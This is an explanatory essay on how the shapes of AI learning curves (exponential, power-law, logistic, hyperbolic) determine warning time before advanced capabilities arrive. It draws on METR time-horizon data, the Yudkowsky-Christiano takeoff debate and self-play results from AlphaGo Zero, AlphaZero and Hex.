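# What the Shape of AI Learning Curves Implies About Warning Time

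## What is an AI learning curve, and what is warning time?

An AI learning curve is a graph of how the performance of artificial intelligence (AI) systems changes with the length of training, the amount of computing power, or the date. Researchers use these curves to compare methods and to plan larger systems. The curves also matter to anyone who has to prepare for an ability that no AI system has yet, such as running a whole AI research programme without human help. Warning time is the interval between the first reliable sign that an ability is coming and the date on which a system has it. Whether people can expect years of warning or only weeks depends partly on the shape of the curve. It also depends on which curve they are looking at, because people often confuse graphs that have quite different axes.

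### What goes on the axes

Most of the curves in current debates describe language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers train these models in stages. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. The horizontal axis of a curve commonly shows training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

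Pretraining loss is a common choice for the vertical axis. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on the fourth is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". That loss is 0.69 if the probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one tenth, and zero if the model was certain, so lower is better. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over all the tokens (words or fragments of words) in a text the model has not seen before.

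Pretraining loss reflects only part of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

A benchmark score, usually the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a system gets right, comes closer to what most people mean by ability. Its weakness is its units. A student who gets six marks out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but nobody would say 50 per cent better. A score that stops rising at 100 per cent may only mean that the test has run out of hard questions. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* therefore advises readers to check the units before they infer a rate of progress from a benchmark. The research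 group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This reduces the ceiling problem, but the index still has no natural zero or unit.

### Training curves, scaling curves and historical trends

A training curve follows one system as it learns. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself starts with random moves and improves by the hour; its playing strength, plotted against hours of training, is a training curve. (The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which predicts who will beat whom.)

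A scaling curve compares many systems that differ in size or in the amount of compute or data used to train them. The best-known examples come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Its plots, which the programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces, show that the loss on unseen text falls as a power law (defined below) as compute, data or the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, increases.

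A historical trend tracks the performance of the best systems over time. In Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 145 in March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 that August, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached about 159 in March 2026.

A bend in one of these graphs is not a good reason to expect one in the others. A training curve usually flattens towards the end of a run because that model is getting close to the best performance its size and data allow. A bigger model trained on more data would also flatten, but at a better level. Many training curves can therefore flatten while the scaling curve shows no sign of levelling off.

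The step from scaling curve to historical trend changes the shape itself. Suppose the loss L falls with compute C as

L = a × C^(−b),

where a and b are constants, and suppose developers double their compute every d years. After t years compute has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d), so the loss has shrunk by a factor of 2^(−bt/d). That is a power law in compute and an exponential decline in time. With b at 0.05 and a doubling every six months, the loss falls by 6.7 per cent a year. If budgets tighten and the doubling time stretches to a year, the fall slows to 3.4 per cent a year. Anyone watching only the calendar would report that progress had halved, although nothing about how models learn had changed. Better training methods can do the opposite and speed up the historical trend while compute stands still.

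In November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining losses of 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted them against release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, and found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. This historical trend does not show whether the models had more compute or made better use of it, which is presumably why Raschka would still like to see the same losses plotted against training compute.

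Changing the vertical axis can mislead just as much, because loss can stay nearly flat while capabilities improve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The two had roughly equal pretraining losses, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, makes the same observation over a longer period. OpenAI's loss figures barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly.

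Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this gap for reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. At a constant pretraining loss, their ECI scores still rose about 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best such models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, roughly half of recent progress would not show up on a loss curve.

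### Four shapes

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, so its doubling time is constant. A quantity that doubles every six months goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 in 18 months.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Doubling the side of a square, for example, quadruples its area, whatever the size of the square. For language models, the output is the loss, which falls by about the same percentage with each tenfold increase in compute. Each further cut of that percentage therefore requires ten times as much compute as the last.

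An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic function, which grows fastest exactly halfway to the ceiling. Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve because they cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth because each doubling takes less time than the one before. A comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* describes both with one equation, g = s × y^B, where y is the level of the quantity, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. When B is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. When B is 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to the level, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next ones take four, two, one and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into sixteen years, so the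 formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity can do that, so the formula must fail at some point before that date, but the formula doesn't show when.

How each shape looks depends on the scales of the graph's axes. A semi-log graph has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. On a log-log graph, both axes are logarithmic.

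| Shape | Plain paper | Semi-log paper | Log-log paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Rises ever more steeply | Straight line | Bends upwards |
| Power law | Curve whose bend depends on the exponent | Bends towards the horizontal | Straight line |
| S-curve | Nearly flat, then steep, then flat | Straight at first, then levels off | Bends upwards, then levels off |
| Hyperbolic | Climbs towards a vertical wall | Bends upwards | Bends upwards more sharply |

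A straight line on a graph means little until the reader knows the scales of its axes. The early part of an S-curve is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential, whatever the scales.

### Warning time and what uses it up

Warning time is the time between the first reliable sign that an ability is coming and the date it arrives. The shape of the learning curve determines how long that is, in ways that take some algebra to work out. But both dates are harder to pin down than they seem, and the people who need the warning never get all of that time.

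Suppose an ability arrives eighteen months after its first sign in the data. If testers take three months to confirm the sign and the developer waits another nine before publishing, the public has six months of warning. If lawmakers start work at publication and need a year to pass a law, it comes into force six months after the ability arrives.

Measurement is the first difficulty, and it seems to be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

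Delays in publication can take away more warning time. Cotra and Denain date the break in OpenAI's loss figures to February 2026, but the public first saw those figures on 22 November, about nine months later. The delay had an ordinary commercial reason. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the decision to publish took some thought because the numbers show competitors where the company stands. Not all nine months were lost warning, though, because even OpenAI needed several more models after the break before it could tell a new trend from one lucky result.

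According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of test data was small. The blog's author thinks an artefact is unlikely. The word "reliable" in the definition is hard to apply because informed people can still disagree about whether the same bend is a sign of anything.

The arrival date is also ambiguous. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than any the public can use. An ability can therefore exist inside a company before outsiders see any sign of it, which makes their warning time negative.

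### Yudkowsky and Christiano

The argument over how much warning to expect is older than most of these measurements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the pessimistic case in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people obey it because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

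Yudkowsky argues that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability. There may well be signs that it is close, but people will always be able to dispute them. When a program wins at chess or Go, sceptics can reply that the game was easier than people had thought, and sometimes they are right. Experts close to the work are also poor guides. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers whose estimates varied so much with the wording of the question that they probably did not come from any model of progress. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do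 every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but their answer rose to 121 years when they were asked the nearly equivalent question about every *occupation*.

The historical cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because Wright's and Fermi's predictions are famous partly for being so wrong, and Yudkowsky doesn't count the inventions whose arrival experts predicted fairly well. The social claim is harder to dismiss because it requires only that people keep disputing what the curves mean until very late, even if the curves are informative.

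Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known opposing view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the passage from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. Christiano expected it to be slow, meaning that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes this definition and compares it with past economic growth. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be difficult to overlook because it is several times the world economy's normal rate.

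The reasoning is economic. Many developers compete to make AI as useful as they can, so a slightly worse version of any powerful system should exist first and already be in profitable use. By the time AI could overturn the world, weaker AI would have visibly changed it. Christiano was not reassured by this, because the whole process might last only a few years, and unprepared governments could easily waste them. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reserved "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, whereas even the hyperbolic sequence of doublings in eight, four, two and one years counts as slow under Christiano's test.

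The obvious objection is that output may be a late indicator. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that it is hard to construct a plausible scenario in which AI noticeably affects world output well before it becomes superintelligent. A reply beneath the post, apparently by Christiano, works through a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and AI output triples every year. Total output is then human output, set at 1, plus AI output. Over four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, which takes the total from about 1 to 2. With a little human growth on top, that is the four-year doubling. The next year, AI output grows from 100 to 300 per cent of human output and the total goes from 2 to 4, so the first one-year doubling starts just as the four-year doubling ends.

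The result depends on the growth rate. If AI output rose tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI output was only an eighth of human output, and the four years before it would have looked close to normal. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one third. The reply records its writer's move from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50.

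A gradual takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to its neighbours but the slope is steep. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, which the post describes, AI goes from 20 per cent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 per cent in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

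The two positions conflict less than is often assumed. Yudkowsky denies that there will be a sign everyone accepts, and Christiano predicts large economic effects. Both could be right, because the world economy could double in four years while people still disagreed about the cause. They mainly disagree about whether weaker AI will be useful enough, and spread fast enough, to have a large effect on the world economy before much stronger AI exists.

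Neither essay relied on measured curves of AI performance, and the curves published since have not brought agreement. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. When OpenAI released its loss figures, Yudkowsky replied, in a post quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, that "not one soul" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. These statements can both be true, because a developer may know the next model's loss fairly well in advance and still not know what the model will be able to do.

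## How much warning would each curve shape give?

Measuring ability is hard, but suppose everyone accepts one measure. Let *a* be the level at which observers recognise what is coming, and *b* the level that matters. Warning time is the time the curve takes to rise from *a* to *b*, which we can calculate if we have a formula for the curve.

The general method is to add up small steps. If ability grows at a rate f(y) when it stands at level y, a small gain dy takes a time of dy/f(y), so the whole climb takes

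warning time = ∫ dy / f(y), from y = a to y = b.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses this sum to study AI systems that help build their successors. Most of the warning comes from the levels where growth is slow. On an accelerating curve, those are the low levels, where the ability looks least alarming.

### A formula for each shape

Linear growth adds r units a month at every level, so the climb takes (b − a)/r months.

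Exponential growth from level a to level b takes log2(b/a) doublings, so with a doubling time of d, the warning time is d × log2(b/a). This depends only on the ratio b/a, so going from 1 to 20 takes as long as going from 100 to 2,000.

A hyperbolic curve has the formula y = K/(T − t), where K is a constant and T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Ability reaches level y exactly K/y months before T, so the warning time between levels a and b is K(1/a − 1/b). The first doubling from a takes K/(2a) months, the second takes K/(4a), and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total warning time never exceeds K/a months, however high the threshold b is.

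For a logistic curve, the warning time as ability climbs from a to b is (1/k) × ln[b(M − a) / (a(M − b))], where M is the ceiling and k is the growth rate while ability is far below it. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes ln(81)/k = 4.39/k, or about 6.3 of the early doubling times. If low scores on a benchmark double every six months, scores would therefore go from 10 to 90 per cent in a little over three years.

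A step gives no warning. It is the limit of a logistic curve as k grows. With k at 10 per month, the curve climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in 13 days. Any warning of a step has to come from another quantity that starts changing earlier.

Changing the scale does not change these times, as long as a and b are converted to the new scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The linear formula applied to Elo and the exponential formula applied to the odds give the same number of months between any two programs. The choice of scale does matter to a forecaster who has only the early part of the curve and must decide on which scale to extend it as a straight line.

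### From a day's work to a month's

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. One of their eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data by writing custom code for graphics chips. They count a month of work as 167 hours.

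If the signal is an eight-hour horizon and the threshold is 167 hours, the horizon must grow 20.9-fold, or double 4.4 times, to reach the threshold. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, that would give 31 months of warning. The 3.6-month doubling time in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues would give 16 months.

Other shapes can start from the same point with the same slope. A seven-month doubling time at eight hours means the horizon is growing by 0.79 hours a month. At that constant rate, it would take almost seventeen years to reach 167 hours. A hyperbola with the same initial slope has K = 8 × 7/ln 2, or about 81, so its warning time is 81 × (1/8 − 1/167), or 9.6 months.

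| Shape after the eight-hour mark | Warning if the initial slope matches a 7-month doubling | Warning if it matches a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 201 months | 103 months |
| Logistic, ceiling at 200 hours | 47 months | 24 months |
| Logistic, ceiling at 1,000 hours | 32 months | 17 months |
| Exponential | 31 months | 16 months |
| Hyperbolic | 9.6 months | 4.9 months |
| Step | none | none |

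At the eight-hour mark, every curve in a column except the step has the same height and slope. An observer with perfect data from that day alone could not tell whether the month-long task was ten months or seventeen years away.

More than half of the hyperbola's warning time also passes early, when very little seems to have happened. Going from 8 to 16 hours takes 5 of its 9.6 months. If an institution waits until systems are halfway to the 167-hour threshold, at 83.5 hours, the exponential leaves it seven months to act and the hyperbola leaves it two weeks. Spotting the trend at four hours instead of eight would add seven months of warning on the exponential and ten on the hyperbola, more than doubling the hyperbola's total.

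Ord describes how growth could follow a curve that heads for infinity, using a mechanism that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do the work that produces the next doubling. Because they now think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months, so growth is hyperbolic. Ord objects that each turn of this loop takes some minimum time, because people have to build chips and train models. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the length of the loop shrinks towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. Ord finds it more plausible that growth speeds up for a while, settles into a faster exponential and finally levels off.

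This correction makes little difference to warning time. If no doubling can take less than a month, the hyperbola in the example reaches 167 hours after 10.2 months instead of 9.6. Growth that never reaches infinity can even be faster than the hyperbola over a limited range. Ord mentions a quantity that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and then 30. A horizon that started at eight hours and followed that pattern would pass 167 hours during the ninth month, slightly before the hyperbola.

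Milder acceleration shortens the warning time less. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, the climb takes about 26 months, only five fewer than with a plain exponential. "Faster than exponential" is therefore a poor guide to warning time unless we also know how quickly the doubling time shrinks.

An infinite time horizon is also less absurd than it sounds. It would mean that a system never fails on the kinds of task in the test, though it could still lack abilities that the test does not cover. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures, which goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100 per cent.

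### From compute to months

Scaling curves give warning in multiples of compute, and converting that into months requires an assumption about how fast compute grows. If compute grows by a constant factor G each year, and reducible loss (the part above the floor that no model can get below) follows a power law in compute with exponent α, then reducible loss halves every ln 2/(α × ln G) years.

With an exponent α of 0.05, halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes 8.6 years. The time depends heavily on the exponent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a later fit, from the study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, in which the same halving takes only about 90 times as much compute, or 2.8 years at the same growth rate.

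Fogelson and colleagues also describe a simple way to derive time horizon from loss. Suppose a task consists of n steps and one failed step ruins it. If each step fails with probability ε, the system has an even chance of finishing when n is about 0.69/ε. That is about 69 steps at a failure rate of 1 per cent and 138 at half a per cent, so halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. Since the failure rate, like the loss, halves at regular intervals, the horizon should double at regular intervals, as it has.

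The shape fits much better than the speed. If each halving of the error takes 90 times as much compute, compute would have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year for the horizon to double every seven months. Better training methods, which act like additional compute, can explain some of the gap between that rate and the actual growth in compute. Some of the gap probably also arises because a failed step often doesn't ruin the task. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Even a developer who knows exactly when the loss will halve cannot work out from that when AI will be able to complete a month-long task.

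Slower growth in compute would lengthen the warning. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the horizon as a product of compute and better algorithms, and assumes that finding better algorithms requires compute for experiments. In this model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth halved, the doubling time would rise from seven months to fourteen, and the climb from 8 to 167 hours would take 61 months. The model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up progress through software improvements alone, so it does not cover the case in which warning would be shortest.

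### Releases turn a smooth trend into jumps

The public sees only isolated points on the curve, because new models come out every few months. If the horizon doubles every d months and releases come m months apart, each model's horizon is 2^(m/d) times the previous model's.

| Time between releases | Jump at a 7-month doubling | Jump at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
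| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

If capability grows smoothly and exponentially by a factor of ten each year, a developer that releases once a year will show a tenfold jump from one model to the next, which looks like a break in the trend. Competition makes the jumps smaller because new models come out more often. If three developers each release every six months, evenly staggered, the public gets a new data point every two months.

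Real jumps are harder to interpret because the measurements are noisy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about twelve. A seven-month doubling time would have put Opus 4.6 at 6.4 hours, and a 3.6-month doubling time would have put it at 8.1. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the jump alone is compatible with the seven-month trend, a much faster trend, or almost no progress.

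More frequent releases can also look like faster progress when nothing else has changed, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a check that fills in the days between record-setting models with interpolated values. The acceleration it reports still appears in this check.

The release schedule also rounds the warning time. If a new model comes out every six months, the gap between the first model past eight hours and the first past 167 must be a multiple of six months. A smooth 16-month climb becomes either 12 months or 18. The 4.9-month climb of the faster hyperbola in the example becomes either six months or zero. If the timing of releases is random relative to the trend, the chance of zero is about 18 per cent. With no gap, one model falls short of eight hours and the next can do a month's work, even though the underlying curve has no step. Ord similarly worries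 that AI systems doing AI research would produce larger jumps per release, leaving society no time to learn from the harms of intermediate systems.

Testing uses up more of the warning time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases for lack of capacity. A two-week delay hardly matters on an exponential that doubles every seven months, but on the hyperbola with the same starting slope it takes up the entire last doubling. In May 2026 METR also warned that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Observers using that set could have reliably followed only the first of the 4.4 doublings.

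### Why a distant threshold may not mean more warning

If progress is exponential with a known doubling time, an ability far beyond today's systems will come with plenty of warning. Raising the threshold from a month of work to a year, about 2,000 hours, adds 3.6 doublings, or 25 months at one doubling every seven months.

But nobody knows the future doubling time. Starting from eight hours, a doubling time known to be seven months puts the 167-hour task 31 months away. A doubling time somewhere between 3.6 and 7 months puts the 2,000-hour task 29 to 56 months away. The 2,000-hour task is twelve times as long, but its earliest date comes before the date forecast for the 167-hour task. Anyone who needs to be ready in time has to plan for the early end of the range, not the middle, which is around 42 months.

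A long forecast also leaves more time for the pace to change. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for a year, and every 3.6 months after that. It then reaches 167 hours (a month of work) nine months earlier than the original trend implied, and 2,000 hours (a year of work) 21 months earlier. If the curve turns out to be the hyperbola, the horizon reaches a year of work only two weeks after it reaches a month, so the longer task adds almost no warning time.

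*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) develops a statistical version of this point and tests it on the costs of 53 technologies. It models the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which moves each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If K is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster has estimated the average from m past changes, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m). The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated average. The second term is larger when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. Although solar panels had become about 10 per cent cheaper a year since 1980, the method gave a 5 per cent chance that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

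The overall result for the 53 technologies is encouraging for people who expect useful warning. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting pointless, and the forecast errors were predictable. It is doubtful that this carries over to AI, because none of those technologies could do research to improve itself.

For time horizons, an error in the starting level shifts a forecast by the same amount however far ahead it goes, whereas an error in the doubling time grows with every further doubling. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with more allowance for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor equals 1.2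 doublings, so with a seven-month doubling time, the 31 months could be anything from 22 to 39. The check covers past data, so it doesn't show whether the pace will change.

The shape of the curve is the largest uncertainty, and the data don't show which shape is right. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four ability measures. Progress had sped up on three of the four, but several accelerating curves predicted held-out data about equally well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponential the time-horizon trend should be, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

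Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the same forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, provided a real example by estimating when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. This is a system so good that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. A linear extrapolation of research taste, roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. An exponential extrapolation of staff's self-reported productivity gains from AI gave mid-2028. A model in which AI speeds up its own development gave a median of February 2027. These forecasts range from about three to twenty months after the November post.

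The straight line gives an earlier date than the exponential here, unlike in the table for the 167-hour task, because the two extrapolations use different quantities, with different starting points and thresholds. Knowing the curve's shape is of little use without also knowing how far away the threshold is and how fast the curve is moving now.

### Ceilings above the danger

Growth has to level off eventually, but the logistic rows in the first table show that this adds little warning unless the ceiling is close to the threshold. A ceiling at 1,000 hours adds about a month and a half to the 31-month warning. A ceiling at 200 hours, just above the 167-hour threshold, adds sixteen months. Only a ceiling below the threshold prevents the ability from arriving.

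The ceiling would also be hard to see in time. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours and an initial doubling time of seven months, the doubling time would have lengthened to only about 8.3 months when the horizon reached 167 hours. Noisy measurements could easily hide that change. METR gives a related reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its data, which is that small differences in the data produce very different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is available.

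Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, available training data and intelligence itself. Some of these could be many orders of magnitude above present systems. A shortage of training data could stop progress much sooner, but this would make a difference only if progress stopped below the level that matters.

Some dangers begin at a fixed level of capability. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of a system that can reliably help someone reproduce a software vulnerability, or guide a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. Much of the harm may become possible once a model crosses the threshold, and further improvement then matters less. If the danger depends on many people having the ability, there is a second warning when the most advanced models gain it. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper models with downloadable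 parameters have often matched the leading ones in less than a year, so the second warning lasts about that long.

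## What do self-play games show about the speed of learning?

Board games have produced unusually complete learning curves, because a program can start with random moves and become stronger than any human within a single training run. In 2017 such runs took hours or days. Chess programs as a group, however, took about half a century to go from beginner level to better than the world champion. An argument about warning time can go badly wrong if it confuses the length of one training run with the time it took chess programs as a group to improve.

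### Self-play and the Elo scale

In self-play, a program learns from games against itself. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a Go program from the AI company DeepMind that learned this way. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore likely continuations, and it usually finds better moves than the network alone would choose. The program uses this search to choose moves for both sides. Training then moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. The better network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Because the program plays against itself, its opponent is always about as strong as it is.

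Elo ratings predict results by a simple formula. If player A has rating r_A and player B has rating r_B, A's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)).

A 200-point lead in Elo rating gives a player an expected score of 76 per cent, and a 400-point lead gives 91 per cent, or odds of ten to one.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain how Elo ratings relate to playing strength. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player has a strength γ, and A's expected score against B is γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B). Fogelson and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each player holds as many tickets as their strength and one draw decides the winner. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by γ_A gives 1/(1 + γ_B/γ_A), which is the Elo formula if a player's rating r is 400 × log10(γ). Because Elo is logarithmic,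 a player rated 400 points higher has ten times the strength.

If a program's Elo rating rises by c points with every tenfold increase in training compute C, its strength grows in proportion to C^(c/400). A straight line on a plot of Elo against the logarithm of compute therefore means that strength follows a power law in compute. If c is 400, strength is proportional to compute, and a program with twice its opponent's training compute should win two games in three.

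### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The two most famous self-play curves date from 2017. Current systems are very different, but these curves show how fast performance can rise during training.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero started from random play and trained for about three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself. After three hours it concentrated greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours its games showed the fundamentals of territory and influence. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months before beating the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none.

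The program improved smoothly, but it did not learn skills in the order people do. It learned ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human players learn early, much later in its training. An observer who used ladders as a sign of basic competence would have recognized that competence too late.

A second run lasted 40 days, used a network with twice as many layers, and reached a rating of 5,185. According to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*, the three-day version was already above 4,000, and the best human player, Ke Jie, was at about 3,700. More than a month of extra training and a larger network thus added less than 1,200 points. The ratings were fairly reliable. Based on its rating, the 40-day program should have won about 87 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, which was rated 4,858, and it won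 89.

AlphaZero was a more general version of the same method. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained separate copies for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, each starting from random play. They compared these copies with the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and with AlphaGo Lee in Go.

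| Game | Reference program | Time to pass it | Length of run | Self-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | Under 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 34 hours | 21 million |

Most of the improvement again came early. After five more hours of training, the final chess program played Stockfish in a match at slower speed, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. That score of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of only 100 Elo points. Part of the flattening comes from the Elo scale, because strong chess players draw most of their games and draws compress rating differences. In shogi, where draws are rare, AlphaZero scored 91 per cent against Elmo, a lead of about 400 points.

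AlphaZero's short training time also depended on a great deal of hardware. It generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, so the nine-hour chess run used 45,000 chip-hours. On a single chip, the same learning curve would have stretched over about five years.

### Hex and the price of a rating point

To measure how playing strength depends on compute, researchers need to train many programs of different sizes instead of relying on one famous run, so they need a game small enough to train them all. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones to connect their own two sides of the board. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so researchers can easily adjust the difficulty.

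Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of these programs and rated them by having them play each other in matches of 1,024 games. Because the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, Jones set perfect play at zero and measured all other play as a distance below it. The training took about 500 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards.

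Each run followed a rough S-curve, from random play up to a plateau. Across all the runs, the best performance at each level of compute stayed flat at random play, then rose in a straight line by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, then flattened again at perfect play. By the fitted formula, random play on the 9×9 board is about 1,860 Elo points below perfect play, so reaching perfect play takes roughly 4,000 times as much compute as the first improvement over random play.

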